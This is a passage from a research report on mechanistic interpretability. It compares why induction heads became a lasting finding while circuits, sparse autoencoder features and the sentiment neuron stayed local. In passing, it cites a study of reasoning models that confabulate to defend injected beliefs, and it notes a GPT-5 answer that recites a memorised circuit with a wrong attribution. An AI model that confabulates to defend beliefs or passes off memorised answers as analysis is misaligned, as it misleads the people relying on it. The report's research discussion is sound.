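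In the view of Hase and colleagues, causal tracing still shows where a model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt, but where best to change the fact is a separate question. Tracing helped reveal that MLP layers are important at the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token. They suggested that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Their experiments covered short English prompts and models no larger than GPT-J, so the pattern could differ in larger models.

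The practical side of the work has lasted better than the theory. Sharkey and colleagues cite research on editing and intervening on single layers as a sign that layers are too coarse a unit for dividing up a network. But Barez and colleagues still list knowledge editing among the ways interpretability might support AI safety.

For induction heads, Feucht and colleagues' patching experiments showed that the location researchers identify does help predict where an intervention will have an effect. However, patching is more like causal tracing than editing, so this is not quite the same test that failed for stored facts.

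## Contrast cases: findings that held but stayed local

Eight months after the induction-heads paper, a team at Redwood Research published a much larger circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, Mary. Nobody has refuted the main account, and researchers still use it, but its details have carried over to other models less reliably than induction heads have. Three other well-known results have also carried over less widely than their fame would suggest: an algorithm for modular addition, the features that sparse autoencoders find, and a neuron that tracks sentiment.

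### The circuit for indirect objects

On this task, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. The average gap between the two names' logits was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues traced this preference backwards from the output using path patching, a method they introduced. It replaces a head's output with its output on a different sentence, but only along chosen routes to later parts of the model. They arrived at 26 attention heads, which carry out three main steps:

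1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before.
2. At the end of the prompt, "S-inhibition heads" read this information and change the queries of the heads in the next step, so that those heads avoid "John" (the S stands for subject).
3. "Name-mover heads" attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction.

Wang and colleagues used the repeated-token test from Olsson and colleagues to confirm that two of the heads in the first step are induction heads. At the second "John", they attend to "went", the word after the first "John". The later heads get the position of the first "John" from their output, whereas the original description would have the induction heads promote "went". To show this, the researchers gave the induction and duplicate-token heads the outputs they would have had if the first "John" had been in a different place. Compared with patching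 the S-inhibition heads themselves, this did at least 88% as much damage, while using outputs from sentences with a different name in the same place did less than 8% as much. The circuit therefore extends the earlier finding, although the researchers didn't work out how an induction head encodes a position.

They also found heads that were not part of the three-step algorithm. Two "negative name movers" lowered the logit of the name they attended to. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

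The account led to a correct prediction about when the model would fail. If the model finds the right name by avoiding the repeated one, repeating both names should cause more errors. When an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" came between the two mentions of John, GPT-2 Small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

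### What the circuit's score measures

To test whether the 26 heads were enough, Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences containing three different names. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. This score, called faithfulness, can be high even if the circuit leaves out a backup mechanism, so they also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They usually did, but a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the original logit difference.

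The 87% also depends on how the test is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) varied the procedure while keeping the circuit the same. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but had tested it by removing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues removed individual connections instead, which matches the description better, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when they replaced outputs with those from a single other sentence instead of an average, and when they removed heads at every token instead of only at the tokens where the circuit doesn't use them.

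The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives substantially higher scores for their circuit. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

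Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, not that the circuit is wrong. Replacing outputs with their averages keeps the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose which name. Setting outputs to zero removes that information, so the circuit has to include whatever supplies it. The choice also affected results from *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that searched for circuits for this task in six models. Its patching scores were all at least 0.91, but with everything outside the circuit set to zero, the scores ranged from 0.24 in Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 in Phi-2.

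More recently, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that the 26-head circuit made the same choice as GPT-2 Small on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the prompts the model got wrong, the circuit gave the right name. This difference barely affects an average score because the model makes so few mistakes, only 225 in one set of 26,000 prompts. On that set, restoring 63 combinations of head and token position raised the share of reproduced mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1% and hardly changed agreement on the other prompts. The original circuit therefore explains GPT-2 Small's correct answers on this task well but its mistakes poorly.

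### The circuit in other models

Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 Medium and saw signs of more complex behaviour. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, studied that model thoroughly and found every type of head from the original circuit there, but the negative name mover's role had changed. It attended only to the second mention of the subject and lowered the subject's logit, which made it the most important single head for getting the answer right.

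Merullo and colleagues then tried a different task, in which the model reads a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and has to give the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 most important heads for this task, 25 were also among the most important for indirect objects. The main difference was in the middle step, where another group of heads signalled what the name movers should attend to, rather than what they should avoid. The inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours, so it didn't help. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of these questions right. When the researchers adjusted four heads to act as they do in the indirect-object circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is the best evidence that the circuit is not limited to identifying indirect objects.

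The broadest study of transfer, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), followed the circuit through training in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, at about the time the models learned the task. Individual heads then joined and left the circuit. One head in the smallest model became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, while the model's performance stayed the same. To check whether the algorithm had changed, the researchers measured how much of the effect at each of its three steps came from the expected type of head. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they stayed fairly stable for the rest of training.

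Tigges and colleagues also found that the 160-million-parameter model used no duplicate-token heads, while the larger ones did. Heads resembling GPT-2's negative name movers helped in Pythia, because they suppressed the wrong name. Other researchers had by then described these heads more generally, as suppressing any repeated word the model is already likely to predict. All the Pythia models share a design and a training set, so their agreement is weak evidence about other model families.

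Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared models from different families and found that the most important heads differed between them. In Pythia 1B, removing previous-token heads did the most damage, cutting accuracy by 82 percentage points. In OLMo 1B, removing those heads slightly improved accuracy, and the S-inhibition heads mattered most. In OLMoE, a model that routes each token through a few of its many subnetworks, the name movers mattered most. This would mean that the models have the same types of head but rely on them differently. The result needs confirmation, however, because Xu reports that GPT-2 Small prefers the right name only 57% of the time, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%, so the setups may differ.

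Circuits can also differ between versions of the task in a single model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied the subject matter of the sentences and compared the most important connections in GPT-2. The average overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, was 0.30. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 46. Varying the syntax gave an overlap of 0.57, and varying the complexity gave 0.54.

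Low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked different but worked about equally well on each other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of tokens returned different circuits, so part of the variation comes from the search. Some of the apparent differences between indirect-object circuits could also come from the search.

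### A shared test case

The circuit has been most influential as a test case. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, describes researchers using the task to test methods on GPT-2 Small, Mamba and toy models. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) analysed the circuit with sparse autoencoders, and the results closely matched the original heads. It also found differences between sentences that name Mary first and those that name John first, which earlier work had treated as equivalent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the task partly because the results could be compared with the existing literature. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) used this circuit and induction to check how its method of inserting content into a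 model works.

Popularity makes a circuit less useful as a test case. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes a GPT-5 answer that describes the circuit's types of head, gives layer and head numbers, and wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic. If an AI system has memorised the published answer, "finding" the circuit is no evidence that it can analyse a network.

Other researchers replicated this finding, corrected it, reused its heads to explain another task and adopted path patching. But its head types are harder to identify in a new model than induction heads. A researcher can find candidate induction heads in any model by giving it a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. "Name mover" and "S-inhibition head" are roles in one kind of sentence, so identifying them means tracing the circuit again. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues noted that nobody had yet characterised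 what name movers do across ordinary text.

### Addition on a clock

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. They explained this network in more detail than anyone has explained GPT-2 Small, but it only does this calculation.

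A clock face shows the idea. To add 5 hours to 9 o'clock, turn the 9 into an angle (270 degrees) and the 5 into another (150 degrees), and add them. The total, 420 degrees, is a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The network represents each number *a* by the sine and cosine of an angle *wa*, where *w* is a multiple of 360/113 degrees. It can then combine the angles of *a* and *b* by multiplication:

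cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A similar identity gives the sine. For each possible answer *c*, the network's logit is roughly a sum of terms of the form

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

for a few values of *w*. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. Using several values of *w* makes the wrong answers easier to rule out, because they rarely score well on all of them.

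The network first memorised its training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly, a delayed jump known as grokking. Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they measured its parts during training and found that it had developed gradually before accuracy jumped. The same kind of internal warning was possible in the example with three multiplied numbers.

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can solve the same problem in another way. In the "pizza" algorithm, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, halfway between them. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it lies at 1 o'clock, directly opposite. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network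 can read the answer from the line. The weakness of this method is that two numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, which lies on every line. The strength of the signal is proportional to

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|

so it depends on the difference between the two numbers, which has no effect on it in the clock algorithm. A network can get around this by using several values of *w*, since a pair that is opposite at one value needn't be at another.

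The algorithm a network learned depended on details such as how freely it could vary its attention, and some networks ran more than one algorithm in parallel. The original analysis was right about the network it described, but the natural assumption that any network solving this task must use the clock algorithm was wrong.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) nevertheless extended the approach to other mathematical groups and found families of related solutions, though the solution a network learned within a family varied between training runs. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the clock algorithm. This is a much bigger step than moving between toy networks, but the finding still concerns only arithmetic, whereas induction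 applies wherever text repeats.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders spread faster than either of these circuits. According to Barez and colleagues, the method could extract features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Later work clearly built on the method, but it's less clear that it built on the individual features, because it's hard to build on a feature that disappears when someone repeats the analysis.

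*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on the same activations from the same model, with only the random seed changed. In an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features also appeared under another seed. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the then-standard type. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way of breaking up a model's activity but not a definitive list of what the model uses. The unshared features may still be meaningful, since there can be several reasonable ways to divide up the same activity, but two teams can't assume they are studying the same objects, even in the same layer of the same model. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

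Induction heads don't have this problem within a given model. The heads are part of the network, so everyone who downloads GPT-2 small gets the same 144 attention heads, and two researchers who run the same test will rank them in the same order. The seed matters only when someone trains a new model. Even then, Trott found that previous-token heads appear at a similar point in training, though their position in the network varies.

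In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which reported how well the features helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, did this almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. Classifiers using a few autoencoder features did noticeably worse on those unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only part of the gap. The team decided to give this line of research lower priority but didn't rule out other uses.

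Detecting known concepts is a hard test for sparse autoencoders, because a researcher with labelled examples can train a classifier to do it. Peng and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Luger and colleagues' 2026 analysis of a rhyming head fits this view, since they used features to find out what the head was matching. The negative result therefore counts against using the features to detect known concepts, but doesn't show that they are useless for exploration.

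### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a recurrent network, a type that predates transformers, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although the network was trained without sentiment labels. On a standard set of film reviews, a classifier that used only this unit was 92.3% accurate, compared with 92.9% for one that used all 4,096. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network generated positive or negative reviews.

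These measurements showed that the sentiment neuron contained information about sentiment and could influence the output, but not that the network kept sentiment only there. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found that removing the neuron from the same network barely affected a classifier's accuracy and could even improve it. A classifier given 100 units chosen at random outperformed one that used the sentiment neuron alone. Sentiment was therefore spread across the network, although it was convenient to read from that one neuron.

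The finding also gave others little to look for in their own models. It identified one unit in one network, without explaining how earlier parts of the network computed its value or giving any reason to expect a single such unit elsewhere. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), by Tigges and a different group of colleagues, found that GPT-2 and Pythia models also represent sentiment, but along a direction that combines many dimensions of the residual stream. Removing that direction eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. The paper also found that the models store some of a sentence's sentiment at its commas, a detail about transformers that the 2017 finding could not have suggested.

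## Which features let the finding compound

Seven features of induction heads could explain why so many researchers built on them:

- Cheap test: anyone with a model's weights can quickly check whether the finding holds there.
- Token function: the component works on the tokens a model reads, rather than on a human concept such as sentiment.
- Rewarded: what the component does lowers the loss that training minimises.
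- Readable: researchers could work out the mechanism inside a small model.
- Loss curve: the loss during training shows when the mechanism arrives.
- Graded: the authors rated the evidence for each claim separately.
- Replicated: outsiders' replications appeared alongside the finding.

A feature isn't sufficient if a failed finding also had it, and it isn't necessary if a successful finding lacked it. Induction heads have all seven features, so testing necessity requires a second successful finding. Function-vector heads are the best candidate because two groups found them independently, Yin and Steinhardt used them to correct the account of in-context learning, and other researchers have since repeated the ablations in new kinds of model.

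| Finding | Outcome | Cheap test | Token function | Rewarded | Readable | Loss curve | Graded | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Compounded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Function-vector heads | Compounding | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Class-selective neurons | Failed | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Saliency maps | Many failed | Yes | – | – | – | – | No | No |
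| Single-neuron concepts in BERT | Failed | Yes | No | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
| Stored facts | Failed | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Indirect-object circuit | Partly local | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Modular addition | Mostly local | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Local | No | Partly | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
| Sentiment neuron | Local | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

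Some entries are judgement calls. Saliency maps get dashes because they are a method, so they have no function that training could reward. Class-selective neurons get a "partly" because detecting a class seems useful for classification, but networks kept nearly all their accuracy without these neurons.

Function-vector heads and stored facts have identical entries in the table but opposite outcomes, so the seven features can't fully explain the outcomes. The table's most obvious omission is whether the claim was right. Function-vector heads still mattered when researchers controlled for induction heads, but the claim that a fact sits in a particular layer did not hold up once someone tried editing other layers.

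The modular addition finding had four of the seven features but led to little work outside arithmetic, so those four together aren't enough. The finding on function-vector heads did well without five of the seven.

### A cheap test that can fail

Class-selective neurons, saliency maps and BERT's single-neuron concepts all came with quick tests, but those tests rarely came out negative. Some saliency maps looked convincing on networks with random weights, and annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in BERT's neurons. The test for induction heads, by contrast, uses repeated random tokens, where a head has one right place to attend, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores close to zero.

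Later researchers ran the prefix-matching test themselves, which is better evidence of its importance than citations are. Yin and Steinhardt calculated their scores with TransformerLens, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* used the test to choose which heads to trace.

Most circuits have no such fixed procedure. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the defensible choices in circuit analysis and reported a flip rate of 0.73 for the resulting evidence. Standardising the metric lowered the rate more than standardising any other choice, but removed only 0.14 of it. Induction scores also depend on settings, but the 2022 formula and TransformerLens's default normally rank heads in the same order because they differ by a constant factor.

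Researchers have adopted the test more widely than the claims about what the heads do for a model. Across eight small models, Saldaña Ulloa found a correlation of 0.57 between a model's highest induction score and how much it gained from context. With so few models, that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.14).

### Trott's explanation

Trott gives the most explicit account of why induction heads appear in so many models. He proposes two criteria for mechanisms that are likely to generalise. The first is that the function should be closely tied to the token sequences the model works with, and that researchers shouldn't have defined it beforehand in terms of abstract human concepts. Induction heads check what followed the current token the last time it appeared. This obviously helps predict the next token, so training should favour it in almost any language model.

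Trott's second criterion is that the operation should be concrete but open to abstraction. A head that matches exact repeats might also match similar words, and would then help explain higher-level behaviour such as in-context learning. He acknowledges that researchers dispute how directly induction heads are involved in in-context learning.

The table partly supports him. Findings that started from human categories, such as image classes, song titles and facts, mostly failed. Modular addition, which works on the model's own inputs, held up in the networks where researchers found it.

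Other cases fit the first criterion less well. Function-vector heads carry tasks that people chose, such as naming capital cities, and Yin and Steinhardt studied them in 12 models. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "one" into "two". They appear in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 31 million to at least 12 billion parameters. The days of the week are a human invention, but text contains so many ordered lists that training rewards knowing them. Whether training rewards a function may therefore matter more than whether the function involves a human concept. It is also hard to judge in advance what training will reward, as class-selective neurons showed.

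A mechanism can meet the first criterion without being the same circuit in every model. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that the negative heads in GPT-2 Small mainly lower the logit of a token the model is about to repeat, which reduces the model's loss overall. This explained both the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit and the "anti-induction heads" that Olsson and colleagues had noticed. Later, *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found that models' performance on a naming task dips below chance during training because harmful copying develops while suppression is still weak. Its main causal account covers three Pythia models. Performance reversed similarly in GPT-2 and OLMo, but the paper doesn't claim they use the same mechanism.

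Trott's experiment can't show that his criteria explain why the heads recur, because he chose previous-token heads partly for meeting the first criterion and didn't track any heads that failed it. His account also covers only recurrence. A mechanism could recur in every model without anyone looking for it, so recurrence makes follow-up research possible but doesn't cause it.

### What evidence from training adds

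Biderman and colleagues credit the success of induction heads to research on how they develop. They argue that studying a finished model reveals what it computes but not why it learned to compute it. They propose three signs of progress, each harder than the last: predicting a property before training finishes, changing it during training, and designing training to produce it.

Research on induction heads has made some progress on all three. Aoyama and colleagues can use the batch and context sizes to predict roughly when the heads form. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* estimated how much each training passage influenced particular heads, then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential passages, at most 10% of the total, delayed or suppressed induction heads. Repeating those passages made the heads form sooner, while removing or repeating random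 ones had little effect. Many of the influential passages were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code. The researchers then had a language model identify the patterns in these passages and write programs to generate similar text, which made induction heads form sooner in models of several sizes.

These interventions changed when the heads formed more than whether they formed. Models trained without the passages eventually scored about the same as models trained with the passages repeated.

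Of the contrast cases, class-selective neurons best support Biderman and colleagues' argument, because studying training explained why networks develop neurons that they later barely need. The other cases fit less well. Researchers followed both modular addition and the indirect-object circuit through training, but neither finding spread as widely as induction heads. Researchers found the BERT illusion by changing the text and the problem with stored facts by editing other layers, so neither correction required studying training.

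The history of the in-context learning claim is a bigger problem for the argument. Biderman and colleagues write that when researchers confirm a link between a mechanism and a behaviour throughout training and across settings, "we can be confident in the link". For large models in 2022, the main evidence was that induction heads and the token-loss difference appeared together during training. Ablations of finished models later undermined the link to few-shot learning. Biderman and colleagues also cite Yin and Steinhardt for the idea that models rely less on induction heads as they memorise tasks in their weights, but Yin and Steinhardt attributed most few-shot ability to function-vector heads, which encode a task shown in the prompt.

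*Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports that when the researchers changed the training data, in-context learning improved or worsened along with induction heads, and calls this direct causal evidence for the 2022 hypothesis. This intervention is better evidence than a coincidence in timing, but repetitive text could teach a model several ways of using its context. The retrained models were also far smaller than 1 billion parameters. Above that size, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads did little special harm. Training experiments are most convincing when researchers also test finished models of the size the claim covers.

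### Readable weights, the loss bump, grades and invitations

Theorists took up induction heads because the mechanism could be read in a small model. Ablations alone would hardly have given them enough detail for a theory of how the heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* proves that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights. In its experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head, and the time it took to appear grew with the square of the context length.

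Later researchers could also check the 2021 circuit in bigger models. In Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that heads with the induction attention pattern had stronger K-composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did. This is evidence that the original wiring also occurs in models with MLPs. But the modular addition finding was at least as readable, so readability probably affects what kind of follow-up a finding gets more than how much it gets.

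The effect on the loss curve mattered most at the beginning. Chris Olah first noticed a bump in the curve of a two-layer model, then looked at which tokens had changed and connected the bump to in-context learning. Later researchers mostly tracked the heads' scores instead.

Only induction heads had graded claims and invited replications, so the table can't separate the effects of the two. There is a good argument for grading, since *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) names the shortage of clear, falsifiable hypotheses as the field's main impediment, and the 2022 grades showed specialists where the evidence was thin. The grades helped other readers less, and a 2026 overview, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, still describes induction heads as key to in-context learning. Critics probably benefited more from the 2022 paper's precise definition of token-loss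 difference, because Yin and Steinhardt could calculate it for their ablated models and show that it gave different results from few-shot accuracy.

Olsson and colleagues took the idea of inviting comments partly from an experiment by the online journal *Distill*. The people they invited were already investigating induction heads, so outside interest began before the behavioural test, the grades or the invitations were public. Those features therefore didn't start the follow-up, though they may have sustained it.

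Open tools and models also helped, though they were available for other findings too. For example, researchers used Pythia to study the indirect-object circuit and sentiment as well as induction heads.

### Ease, fame and hindsight

Copying may be the easiest mechanism to find in a language model. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) points out that some of a network's computations are probably easier for people to understand than others, and that methods which explain only the simple ones may work poorly on whole networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls the reliance on hand-picked results from toy models "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about searching for lost keys where the light is best.

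This explanation overlaps with the table, since a token function, a readable mechanism and a quick test are all ways of being easy. Ease alone doesn't make a finding last. BERT's song-title neuron was easy to find but misleading, and the modular addition finding held up even though it took a lot of reverse engineering. But ease may be why researchers could explain induction heads correctly and also check their explanation quickly. If so, looking for more findings like this one means looking for more easy ones, and there may not be many. Researchers didn't choose induction heads at random. *Toward Transparent AI* suggests testing methods on randomly chosen tasks and neurons, which would show how much of a network is this easy to explain.

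Fame is harder to rule out as an explanation. The 2022 paper came from Anthropic, had 26 authors and used the company's own models. Neel Nanda, one of the 26, later surveyed open models and co-wrote TransformerLens. He also made *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* for people who hadn't read the paper. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, has a teaching chapter on induction heads. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) observes that interpretability lacks the clear signals of success that benchmarks give the rest of machine learning. Without them, a famous name has more influence over what people choose to study.

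Prominence alone didn't let findings compound in the case of the sentiment neuron, which came from OpenAI, or saliency maps, which were popular for years. It could explain why so many people ran the repeated-token test, but not why heads in models from other companies pass it. A circuit found by an obscure group might be just as general without anyone having checked. Nanda's role makes the effect of fame especially hard to separate from that of the test's convenience.

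Hindsight affects the table. This report covers induction heads because research on them accumulated, and the seven features come from looking at what induction heads had, so their row was bound to be full. A table built around modular addition might have included "exact formula for the algorithm", and induction heads in large models would have got a "no" for that feature.

A fairer test would fix the list of features now, apply it to newly published findings and count the follow-up research several years later. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that psychology responded to its replication crisis partly with pre-registration, in which researchers record their plans before collecting data. This is practical in interpretability too, since *Explanation Multiplicity* published a timestamped plan before its main experiments. Until someone does this for a set of findings, the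 best evidence is what later researchers used. By that standard, the random-token test is the best supported of the seven features, though it would have been of little use if the heads didn't recur across models.

### The claim that failed

Induction heads became famous as an explanation of in-context learning, the claim that later work weakened most. That ambitious hypothesis probably attracted some of the researchers whose work now counts as evidence that the finding compounded. Fewer people might have followed it up if Anthropic had announced only that some heads copy repeated text. This makes induction heads an awkward model of progress, because other researchers could conclude that claiming more than the evidence supports is a good way to attract follow-up work.

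But the ambitious claim about in-context learning was useful even though it failed, because it was definite enough for two groups to test. Yin and Steinhardt used a behavioural score and a loss measure that both came from the 2022 paper, and Şahin and colleagues designed their training method to suppress the copying that the paper described.

Work on stored facts should get the same credit, because causal tracing and ROME remain useful even though its main claim also failed. But that claim was about where models store facts, so without it mostly methods remain. Induction heads are defined by copying, and researchers had described the copying circuit before anyone published the larger hypothesis. When that hypothesis failed, people could still find, remove and explain the copying mechanism.

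On balance, the failure supports using induction heads as an example of how a field can correct itself, although the correction was slow. GPT-2 XL was public in 2022, so anyone with enough computing power could have removed its induction heads and measured few-shot accuracy that year. The result would probably have seemed to confirm the hypothesis, because nobody yet knew to leave the function-vector heads in place.
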